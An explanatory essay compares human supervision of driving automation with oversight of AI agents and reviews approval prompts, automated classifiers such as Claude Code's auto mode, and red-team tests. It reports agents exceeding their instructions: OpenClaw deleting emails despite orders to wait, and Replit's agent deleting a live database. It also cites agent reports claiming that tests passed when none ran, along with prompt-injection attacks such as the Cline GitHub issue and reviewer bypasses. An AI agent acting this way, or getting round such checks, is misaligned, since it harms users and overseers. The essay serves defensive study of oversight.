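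An approval prompt can hold back irreversible actions, but only if the agent still has to ask. Wang and colleagues found that no current product has a principled way to narrow permissions again after users have clicked "always allow". In one accident in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. Wang and colleagues trace this to a setup that let the agent change live systems during development work.

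### What the records revealed in a laboratory

Logs are useful because an agent can reach an acceptable answer in an unacceptable way. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that gives agents ordinary research tasks and checks whether they do them as a scientist would. In one task, the agent had data on fruit flies exposed to a light that switched on and off. It had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average these across the flies.

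The agent produced a tidy file with numbers close enough to the right ones to pass. When the team reviewed its work, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. The result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the same shortcut would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

The lead researcher also described an error that is even harder to see. In another task, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air at each moment of its walk. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The researcher quickly checked for bigger faults by seeing whether the left and right legs alternated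 on the graph, but they may still alternate after a one-frame shift.

The fly case shows that checking the method can catch what checking the answer misses. It doesn't show that auditing afterwards works better than watching live, because the lab examined the agents' outputs and logs only after they had finished. Passi and Singh argue that live monitoring is harder than auditing because the watcher faces the same mass of detail while it keeps changing. That is probably right, since a live watcher would have had to spot one missing step as the agent worked. But a scientist who finds a bad method can run the analysis again, while an audit may come too late to stop a hijack.

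### What drivers have that agent users lack

A driver can see the road without the automation, but an agent's user mostly sees what the software puts on the screen. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of installations of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, with control pages open to the internet. An intruder could use such a page to hide messages from the owner or alter the agent's replies. That would be a break-in rather than an indirect prompt injection, but the display can mislead even without an attacker. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and that its reports can conceal failures.

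An agent's speed also makes it hard to monitor. Five agents produced a 7,230-word log while answering one trivia question, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work between a user's messages lasts about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of stretches lasted over 45 minutes, according to Anthropic. The short stretches end before anyone can read much, and few people will watch the long ones to the end. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked.

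Drivers have also had to prove that they can drive, while people can supervise an agent at a task they could not do themselves. A developer in Dhanorkar and Passi's study released a feature in Go, a programming language the developer hadn't known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

Mistakes by software agents are also harder to define in some ways. A car should stay on the road and avoid pedestrians. But Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent deleting all the temporary files in a project, which may or may not be safe depending on how the owner works. They conclude that only the user can reliably judge whether an action is what the user wanted. This is a good argument for asking the user, but it also means that a mistake may not look wrong on the screen. The user has to compare the action with what they intended, much as the driver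 of a hijacked car has to remember the route.

### A user who struggled to stop her agent

A driver can brake no matter what the automation is doing. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, couldn't stop her OpenClaw agent as easily. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and not to act until she told it to, but it started deleting emails anyway.

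Willison (2026) reproduces an account by Meta's AI alignment director of trying to stop her OpenClaw agent, and describes a screenshot of her messages to it. She asked what it was doing at 6:00 p.m., told it not to do that at 6:01, and was still ordering it to stop at 6:03 as it ran more commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was installed on. She shut down its processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

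The reports rely on Yue's own posts and disagree about the damage. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. There is better evidence that the agent was hard to stop, from the screenshot and from a change to the program. OpenClaw's (2026) notes for a version numbered 24 February list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had typed, as new messages that halt the agent. Tom's Hardware reports that readers told her a plain "stop" would already have worked, because the program recognised that word by a fixed rule. Her longer messages apparently reached the agent as ordinary conversation.

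This was a malfunction, not a hijack by an attacker. Yue's inbox was so large that the software had to compress earlier parts of the conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost. The agent did not try to disguise what it was doing. Yue noticed and recognised the problem within about a minute, and only stopping the agent was slow. A hijacker would try to keep her from noticing or recognising the problem at all.

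An attack on Cline, a coding assistant, shows the difference. Krebs on Security reports that in January 2026 an attacker filed a problem report on Cline's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, where Cline's makers used an agent to process such reports automatically. The report's title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several more weaknesses to get the package into an official update, which installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. Those owners had no suspicious step to watch, so they had no reason to intervene.

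Yue's case shows that a user's order to stop may not work if the agent has to interpret it. It doesn't show how often stopping fails, because it is a single incident with a program that people install and configure themselves, and many agents have a proper stop button. It resembles the driving cases in one respect, because Yue had learned to trust an instruction that had already worked well on a smaller test inbox.

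### Which findings carry over

Expectation mismatch has the best support in software. In the controlled part of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. Although the researchers had told everyone that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code, participants found and fixed only 28 of the 71 errors (39%). In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Victor's test-track drivers were similarly confident in their car despite a warning.

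The drivers had about three seconds, whereas the programmers could take as long as they liked. People who fixed a silent error averaged 10.8 minutes on the task, and those who missed it averaged 5.8. Some of the difference must be time spent on the repair, but the people who missed errors weren't short of time. They stopped looking because the work seemed finished. When the checks visibly failed, participants readily noticed a problem, which matches the contrast between silent failures and takeover requests in cars.

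Skill in the underlying task seems to help. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent errors and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. This suggests that practice at supervising doesn't replace the ability to do the work, which is also Bainbridge's point about operators who lose their manual skills.

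Users' attention probably fades with software agents too, but mainly because they come to trust the agent. Another person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described checking an agent's work at first, then becoming "mindless" once it was clearly doing well. Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions. But the 30% drop in hazard detection over a 40-minute drive shouldn't be applied to agent users, because many of them never watch continuously. Most of the developers Dhanorkar and Passi studied never intended to read an agent's reasoning as it worked.

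Drivers' takeover times in seconds don't apply to people monitoring software agents. Drivers spend part of that time on physical movement, which reading a command doesn't involve. Even in driving, performance depends on the task and the driver's situation awareness, according to *When Context Dominates* (2026). For an agent's user, the time available depends mostly on whether the agent waits for approval.

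Signs of attention in drivers may not carry over to people supervising software agents either. A carmaker can at least check whether a driver is facing the road. In *Looks Fine to Me*, eye movements did not reliably distinguish people who fixed an error from those who missed it. People who fixed it spent 62% of their time not typing, against 43% for those who missed it, probably because they were reading or thinking. A supervisor who looks idle may therefore be paying attention.

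### An experiment that would test the comparison

The most direct test would adapt the studies by Victor's and Nkusi's teams to software. Participants would use an agent for realistic office work in several sessions over two weeks. The agent would never fail for half the participants, and would regularly make and announce mistakes for the rest. In the last session, a planted email would redirect the agent once. Half of each group would get an approval prompt before the harmful action, and the other half would have to notice the action themselves and press stop. A further group would face no attack, to show how often people stop an agent that is working correctly.

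The researchers would record whether each person had the harmful action in view and whether they objected. If expectation mismatch carries over to software agents, many people will look at the action and not object, especially those whose agent has never failed. If fading attention is the main problem, most people who miss the action won't have looked at it. If people with a prompt do no better than people with only a stop button, lack of time isn't what keeps supervisors from intervening.

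The number of correct tasks between the last announced mistake and the attack should also vary. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it may not hold up. If it does, a visible failure makes people more careful for one task at most, and an attacker would only need to wait until one task had gone correctly.

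Each person should face only one attack, so the experiment needs many people. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 40% to 20%, each of the four attacked groups needs about 80 people. That is roughly 330 people, three times as many as Victor's team tested, before adding the group with no attack.

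## Whether better design can keep a supervisor effective

Koopman argues, as do Passi and Singh, that supervisors fail largely because designers give them an impossible job. If so, better design should help supervisors catch more problems. Researchers have tested several remedies in cars and a few in software, mostly against ordinary faults.

Some design changes keep the supervisor watching, and others help them recognise what is wrong. The difference matters most when a hijack looks like normal work. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a good disguise cut the share of hijacks that the supervisor prevented to 12%, because they noticed 80% but recognised only 20% of those. Helping the supervisor notice every hijack would raise the share prevented to 15%, while doubling recognition to 40% would raise it to 24%.

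### Cameras, reminders and a hand on the wheel

UN Regulation 171 relies on keeping drivers looking, through attention checks that lead to warnings and finally to a stop.

Drivers can learn to work around escalating warnings. Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter (2018), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, used owners' videos to time the warnings in an early Tesla version. The car first displayed a message to hold the wheel. It started beeping about 15 seconds later, and after 30 seconds it disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive. At 110 km/h, a driver who waited for the beeps would travel more than 450 metres after the message appeared.

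*Finding windows of opportunity* (Gershon, Haus and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people for their first month with Autopilot in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The drivers learned the sequence of reminders and used the gaps between them to do other things. This is a small study of one car, and a camera that tracks the eyes is presumably harder to get around than a sensor in the steering wheel. But if reminders come at predictable moments, drivers can learn how long they can ignore the road.

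The closest evidence on the kind of monitoring Regulation 171 requires comes from Nkusi's simulator study. The car tracked the gaze of all 45 drivers, and 3 of them hit a barrier. Because the study had no unmonitored drivers for comparison, it can't show how much the monitoring helped. Nobody seems to have measured the regulation's effect on crashes yet. Even a perfect camera could only ensure that the driver is watching when a hijack begins. In Victor's test-track study, more than a quarter of the drivers hit an obstacle, although nearly all of the drivers were watching it.

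Requiring a hand on the wheel had a larger effect in a Delft experiment. In *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020) put 91 students in a desktop simulator for less than three minutes each, while they also had to remember numbers shown on a laptop beside the screen. After about a minute, a fallen tree blocked the road, leaving roughly 5 seconds to respond. After about two minutes, a stalled motorcycle blocked it, leaving roughly 2 seconds. Two groups of 13 supervised a car that would drive into both obstacles unless they intervened.

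Ten of the 13 people with their hands off the wheel did nothing about the tree, compared with 2 of the 13 who had one hand on it. Both groups looked away for about the same share of the time, so time spent watching the road doesn't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that touching the wheel may remind people that they are responsible for driving.

Victor's drivers gained no measurable benefit from holding the wheel. The Delft results may differ because the Delft team counted any steering or braking as a response, whether or not it avoided the tree. The difference may also be due to the drivers, since the Delft students were distracted, while Victor's drivers were watching and trusted the car. Holding the wheel may help distracted people start to act, but it may not make people who trust the car doubt it.

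### Letting the person drive

A carmaker could also avoid asking people to supervise at all. Fewer than about 5% of the studies that Cabrall, Eriksson and de Winter surveyed recommended this, while around 70% or more recommended supporting the supervisor's understanding or making better use of information about the road.

The Delft team tested a compromise in which the person drives and the automation stands by. The system used an eye tracker to detect distraction. In one version, the car took over whenever the driver looked away for too long. In the other, it took over only if it also predicted that it would leave the road or hit something. Because of a programming mistake, drivers could look away for 3 seconds before the system counted them as distracted, twice as long as in the team's earlier work.

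Cabrall and colleagues found that people who drove with an automated backup were distracted 54% of the time, compared with 75% for those who supervised the automation. Drivers with a backup failed to notice or try to avoid 3% of hazards, while supervisors failed to respond to 31%. But drivers with a backup hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of these collisions to system malfunctions and 19 to drivers who tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation. Students who drove without any automation hit nothing in 24 encounters, despite having the same laptop task.

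The experiment is good evidence that driving keeps people more engaged than supervising, but it doesn't show that this backup made them safer. Having the person drive, with automation as the backup, is still the most promising remedy against a hijack in cars. The driver chooses the route, so a planted sign can't easily send the car down the wrong exit, and the backup could be a simple system that doesn't read signs. The automation controlled the car only 17% of the time in the version that took over only when it predicted a collision or road departure, compared with 56% in the other version.

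However, a backup that can take over the steering is also a target for attackers, and the 19 drivers who struggled with it show what could happen if an attacker controlled it. The researchers also tested a backup that gave no sign of being active and found no clear harm. But a driver who doesn't know that the car can steer itself would find it harder to understand a hijack.

A less drastic change is to return control to the person from time to time. The 2018 survey by Cabrall and colleagues describes a 1996 experiment in which people monitored better after temporarily taking back manual control. This might counter boredom and fading skill, but it wouldn't give the driver new information about a plausible manoeuvre.

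### Questions that break the boredom

A small extra task can also relieve boredom. In *Boring but Demanding*, Mishler and Chen showed 117 students a 45-minute video of a drive in a Level 2 car. A vehicle passed in the opposite lane about every two seconds, and the students had to press a key whenever one crossed the centre line. Of the 1,350 vehicles that passed, 68 crossed it.

One group also answered eight spoken questions about general knowledge, such as whether January is the first month of the year. A second group answered questions about the drive, such as whether the speed limit was 55 mph, and a third had no questions. The general-knowledge group caught 98.0% of the hazards and the other two groups about 94.5%, a drop from about 55 missed hazards in every 1,000 to 20. The driving questions may not have helped because people had to look around for the answers, which competed with watching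 the traffic.

Responses slowed despite the general-knowledge questions, with the average time across all groups rising from 1.03 seconds in the first quarter of the drive to 1.11 in the last. The questions made people more willing to report a hazard, which could help when the evidence of a hijack is weak. But the students, unlike the driver of a hijacked car, had practised spotting one obvious event.

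Other interruptions may do harm. *Examining Driver Attention in Automated Vehicles* (Proskurin and Greenlee, 2025) proposed an experiment on push notifications from the car's console and predicted that they would make drivers less vigilant and slower to react. This is only a hypothesis, but it is a reason not to assume that a message on a screen would help as a spoken question did.

### More time for those who need it

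Adaptive time budgets address a different weakness, which is that a fixed budget leaves slow drivers too little time. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports an experiment in which 57 people took over a simulated car at 100 km/h, each in nine combinations of traffic and mental workload, always with a budget of 7 seconds. Nobody crashed, but drivers generally wanted longer, and they performed best when they had 5 to 6 seconds left after taking control.

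The researchers propose adding such a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time $\hat{T}$, with all times in seconds:

$$\text{time budget} = \hat{T} + \begin{cases} 6.35 & \text{if } \hat{T} \le 3 \\ 5.30 & \text{if } \hat{T} > 3 \end{cases}$$

Under the rule, a driver expected to need 2.72 seconds, the average across earlier experiments, would get about 9.1 seconds. Oddly, a driver expected to need 3 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, but a slower driver expected to need 3.5 would get only 8.80.

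The adaptive budgets were 13% closer to what drivers said they wanted than the fixed 7-second budget was. Some of that improvement probably comes from simply giving people more time, and the comparison didn't include a longer fixed budget. No participant experienced an adaptive budget. The method also depends on a takeover request, so it can't help if a hijacked car doesn't issue one.

### Showing what the car can and can't do

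Some displays are designed to improve recognition. The survey by Cabrall and colleagues describes an experiment in which a car signalled its capability by how tightly it held the centre of its lane, and drivers adjusted their trust accordingly. That could warn a driver about faded lane markings, but it would probably mislead a driver whose car had read a planted sign correctly, because the car would show no uncertainty.

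To catch a wrong turn, a driver would need a source the attacker can't alter that compares the car's course with the route they chose. An alert such as "leaving your route" might work, but it seems no one has tested one against a hijack, and it would also go off for every genuine diversion.

### Fewer prompts and better-placed checks

Software designers have more freedom, since an agent can wait for a person to respond. But *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 research proposals and five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents mostly rely on repeated approval. Often the only alternative is an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over.

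A sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses an agent can reach, can reduce permission prompts because the agent can work inside it without asking. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%, but warn that a sandbox protects users only if someone has set its limits correctly.

Fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but they would probably make supervisors only modestly better at recognizing dangerous commands, because most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in the session.

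Another approach is to reuse the boundaries a user has already set, so that requests within them need no new prompt. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a tool that does this with 16 participants. Before the test, only 3 of them said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. All 16 said they would trust the tool over a model's judgement when the two disagreed. This shows that people like the idea, but it doesn't measure whether the tool helps them catch more attacks.

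The timing of checks matters too. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that places checks where they should save the most time, weighing the time each interruption takes against the time needed to redo work after a mistake. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred these intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time.

Those were ordinary mistakes, but an attacker can time a hijack around scheduled checks. With a check after every tenth step, a fault that begins at random continues for four or five more steps on average before the user looks. One that an attacker starts just after a check can continue for nine more. To stop a hijack, the check has to come before the irreversible step, wherever that step falls in the schedule. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that if the agent asks only after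 such a step, "the interaction is notification rather than control".

### Reviewing plans and reports

People do read plans, and they reject 39% of those in Claude Code. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, supervision centred on a plan made problematic actions less common.

A natural extension is to alert the user whenever the agent departs from its approved plan, but these alerts would mostly interrupt harmless sessions, and users would soon learn to dismiss them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 2,646 coding sessions in which an agent had stated a plan, and found that agents abandoned about a quarter of their planned steps. How far they strayed was unrelated to whether a person later had to correct the work.

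Checking the agent's closing report against its plan would be worse. The agents mentioned only about 9% of their actions in these reports. An agent's report tended to match its recorded actions when it had followed its plan, but tended to resemble the plan when it had not. One agent reported that all tests had passed, though its log contained no test runs. These problems arose without an attacker, and they show that a confirmation written by the agent is poor evidence of what it did. A prompt should therefore draw on an independent record.

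### Giving the reviewer the evidence

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of such a prompt so far. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what went into the file.

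In the experiment, 80 volunteers each saw one of four kinds of approval prompt. The first showed a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also quoted the user's original instructions and listed everything the agent had done, in order. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. Each volunteer judged six malicious requests and six harmless ones.

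| Prompt | Malicious requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 1.45 |
| Instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 1.60 |
| Same facts, linked | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 1.77 |

The last column, calculated from the approval rates, is the same measure of discrimination used earlier for drivers and Anthropic's testers. It rises with each version, so the better prompts helped people tell malicious requests from harmless ones rather than just making them refuse more of everything. None of the remedies for cars has such a measured gain in recognition against an attack.

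Most of the gain came from providing more evidence. It is uncertain whether linking the evidence helped further, because the adjusted difference between the last two prompts could plausibly be anything from 20 percentage points fewer malicious approvals to 4 points more. Linking made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such malicious requests with either prompt. An attacker could create such a chain.

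Half the requests in the study were malicious, so it is also a poor guide to daily use. If one request in 1,000 were malicious, a user who refused harmless requests at the rate seen with the best prompt would turn down about 142 of them for every malicious request received. Few people would keep that up, and most would probably start approving more requests of both kinds.

Better prompts also take twice as long to read as the short ones. At the median times, 50 of the best prompts would take nearly 28 minutes, which would encourage people to go back to clicking through them. If a sandbox removed 84% of the prompts, the remaining eight would take about four and a half minutes. The main benefit of reducing the number of prompts may therefore be that people have time to examine good evidence.

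A design that makes an agent's actions easier to check can also make reviewers too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people found errors faster with a redesigned record of the agent's actions, but Hossain and colleagues note that the redesign also increased false confidence. Their own prompt could have the same effect if the software behind it missed a step, because the reviewer would see a clear but incomplete account.

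Two other proposals have no measured effect against hijacks. Tang and colleagues suggest marking on the web page which sections the agent read, which options it considered and which warning signs it found or ignored. This might counter attentional tunnelling by showing the supervisor what the agent skipped. Mitchell and colleagues list having users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. An office worker who had written down "one automatic reply, no other emails" could easily check a resignation letter against that note.

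No display can supply evidence that exists only outside the system, such as whether a department head really approved a refund.

### Planted test cases

In airport baggage screening, software can insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tell screeners whether they spotted the weapons. These tests give screeners something to find, show them what they missed, and let managers measure their performance. An employer could test agent users in the same way by swapping a dangerous command into an approval prompt, as Anthropic did once with each tester. There seem to be no published trials of whether repeated tests keep agent users alert.

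The Delft experiment offers indirect support. Of the 13 people who supervised with their hands off the wheel, 10 did nothing about the first obstacle but only 2 did nothing about the second, even though they had less time to respond. Cabrall and colleagues attribute the improvement to learning, which they don't expect on real roads because hazards there are rarer. In software, planted tests would make apparent hazards more common, but nobody could safely plant steering errors in a car on a public road.

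The benefit may not last. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people became much less likely to fix a silent error after just one correct task. If that result holds, tests would have to be very frequent to keep people suspicious. Even frequent tests wouldn't make up for a lack of evidence. Hossain's reviewers faced an attack in half of their decisions, but when they saw only a short description, they still approved 55% of the malicious requests.

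A useful test would also resemble the user's real work, such as a routine email to the wrong recipient or a correct-looking file built from the wrong data. If every test is a command to wipe the disk, reviewers will learn to look for that command. The software would have to block the test action whatever the user clicked.

Even if such tests didn't make supervisors more alert, they would let an employer estimate what share of attacks a supervisor catches, which approval rates can't show. Someone who catches 10 of 50 planted attacks has a success rate of about 20%, give or take 11 percentage points. The employer shouldn't rely on that person as the last safeguard against attacks of that kind.

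## What automated checks catch and what they leave to people

An employer whose staff catch only a fifth of planted attacks could have software do most of the checking. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, because Anthropic has published its design and several tests of it. OpenAI's Auto-review does a similar job in Codex.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose a developer asks the agent why a program keeps crashing, and a web page the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address. Auto mode has two chances to stop the agent from sending them.

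The first check runs before the page reaches the agent. A program called a probe scans whatever the agent fetches for planted instructions. According to Anthropic, the probe leaves suspicious material in place and adds a warning that tells the agent to distrust it and return to the user's request. The agent could still obey the planted text.

The second chance to catch a hijacking comes when the agent tries to act. Reading files needs no review, and neither do most edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and undo those later. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it blocks the action, it considers the same information again, reasoning in writing, and may then allow the action.

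The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Planted text therefore can't influence the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue for approval. In the example, the classifier would see that the user asked about a crash and that the agent is trying to send passwords to a stranger, which is reason enough to block the action. But the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a computing job using a job number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

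When a check blocks an action, the agent is told why and must look for a safer way to do the task. After repeated blocks, the user goes back to approving actions, or the software ends the run if the agent is running unattended.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer that checks only an agent's requests to act outside the sandbox. The reviewer can see what the agent has read, so it can trace where a detail came from, but text planted in that material can reach the reviewer too.

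In March 2026, Anthropic published its classifier's error rates on 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents, 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped its instructions while trying to help, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Oversteps missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

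The second check removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is based on only 52 oversteps, so it could easily be off by ten percentage points. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up some code doesn't clearly authorise overwriting its history.

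### What a person would add

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer judged the same dangerous commands as the testers did. Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocked 937 of them, including 800 that testers approved, and that testers refused 143, including 6 that the reviewer allowed.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
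| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the reviewer and the tester to allow a command before it ran would have stopped 943 commands in total, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer missed. They refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so they would have caught about 16 of those 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were probably harder for both software and people to recognise as dangerous.

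The calculation assumes that people would read prompts as the testers did. Someone who knows that software is checking everything might read even less. But someone who sees only a few prompts might read them properly, and a person who caught half of the reviewer's misses would raise the total to 94.5%. The calculation also assumes that attacks are as plainly dangerous as these commands. A person who knows what they asked for might contribute more against a disguised action.

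The catch rate also doesn't account for false alarms. If the reviewer still blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions, as it did in March, its $d'$ is about 3.9, compared with 0.78 for the testers. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of actions, but the gap is too wide for that difference to explain.

Real use showed the same pattern. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given their agents different work.

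### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks that had worked, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

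Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Those figures include attacks Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the result on the unseen attacks is better evidence that the improvement extends to new ones.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test indirect prompt injection. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or stolen data.

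| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. If each of the three faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate is about two successes in 2,160. Auto mode had almost nothing left to stop, so the zero success rate with it on is mainly evidence about the models. Codex's protections mattered more, cutting successful attacks by about 70%, though the sandbox may account for some of that reduction, since the unguarded version of Codex lacked it too.

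The comparison between companies is less secure. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the test. It also used its own connection to the web browser, which left out any safeguards in the companies' browser tools. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Zero successful attacks across 72 scenarios is also compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of similar scenarios, and repeating a scenario ten times reveals little about different ones.

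Repeated attempts help an attacker a little. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the attempts were independent, the success rate against Opus 5 would be about 0.13% per attempt, close to the rate Trajectory Labs found for unguarded models.

OpenAI also reports high figures for its own reviewer. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that it refused 99.3% of artificial injection cases and 90.3% of cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. The first figure covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although the researchers thought many of the extra misses were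 too minor to matter. They also found in testing that people and software could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect a system of this kind to ever offer guarantees.

A reviewer is also useful only if the agent accepts its refusals. Trębacz and colleagues monitor for agents that try to game the reviewer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the tests of whether the model obeys restrictions also cover whether it respects Auto-review.

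Tests on fixed sets of attacks are weak evidence of how a check would fare against an expert who studies one particular system. In late August, within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it gets past auto mode 80% of the time. In a few cases, auto mode stopped the agent from halting the harmful code. One successful attack doesn't show that the average attack would work, and Anthropic can presumably fix the weakness it exploits. But attackers can look for an attack that works and reuse it until someone fixes the weakness.

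### Attacks that rely on a false context

A scanner can look for text that reads like an order to the agent, but some attacks contain no such text. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran two of Meta's injection detectors on their 8,400 paired business emails, half of which claimed an authority the user hadn't granted. Given a random attack and a random harmless email, one detector rated the attack as more suspicious 43% of the time and the other 59% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

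The detectors had little chance of doing well because they saw only the email, and recognizing the claim as false required knowing what the user had said. The same limitation applies to scanners like auto mode's probe, which look for signs of hijacking in the material itself. It applies less to the classifier, which compares the agent's action with the user's request.

In another test, an attacking program rewrote emails until an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply. It succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. Without further changes, the best of these emails also worked 63.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. Because the user hadn't authorised the assistant to send anything, a reviewer that compared the action with the request, without seeing the emails, could in principle have blocked every reply,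 but the researchers didn't test such a reviewer.

Such a reviewer has much less to go on when the user's request is broad. If the user says "deal with my inbox", sending a reply is part of the job, and whether a particular reply is right may depend on whether an email is telling the truth. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no rule can settle every such case. Suppose a genuine request and a false one look identical to the agent, even after it has checked everything it can. It must then treat them alike. If it acts with probability $p$,

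$$P(\text{attack succeeds}) + P(\text{genuine request refused}) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

An agent that acts on 10% of these requests falls for 10% of the attacks and refuses 90% of the genuine requests. A separate reviewer with the same information has the same problem.

The equation is hard to dispute, but it applies only to pairs of requests that can't be told apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof doesn't show that such pairs will always exist. An agent with access to the company's approval records could check whether the department head had approved a refund. It could also ask the user, who may know. The user would then be supplying information the software lacks, which is easier than watching for anything that looks wrong.

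### Limits that work without detecting an attack

Some protections work without recognising an attack. An agent that has no access to a password can't leak it, however convincing the instructions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that users can ban particular tools or commands, and that the bans apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission checks. Auto mode also sets aside the very broad permissions that many users have granted, such as permission to run any Python code.

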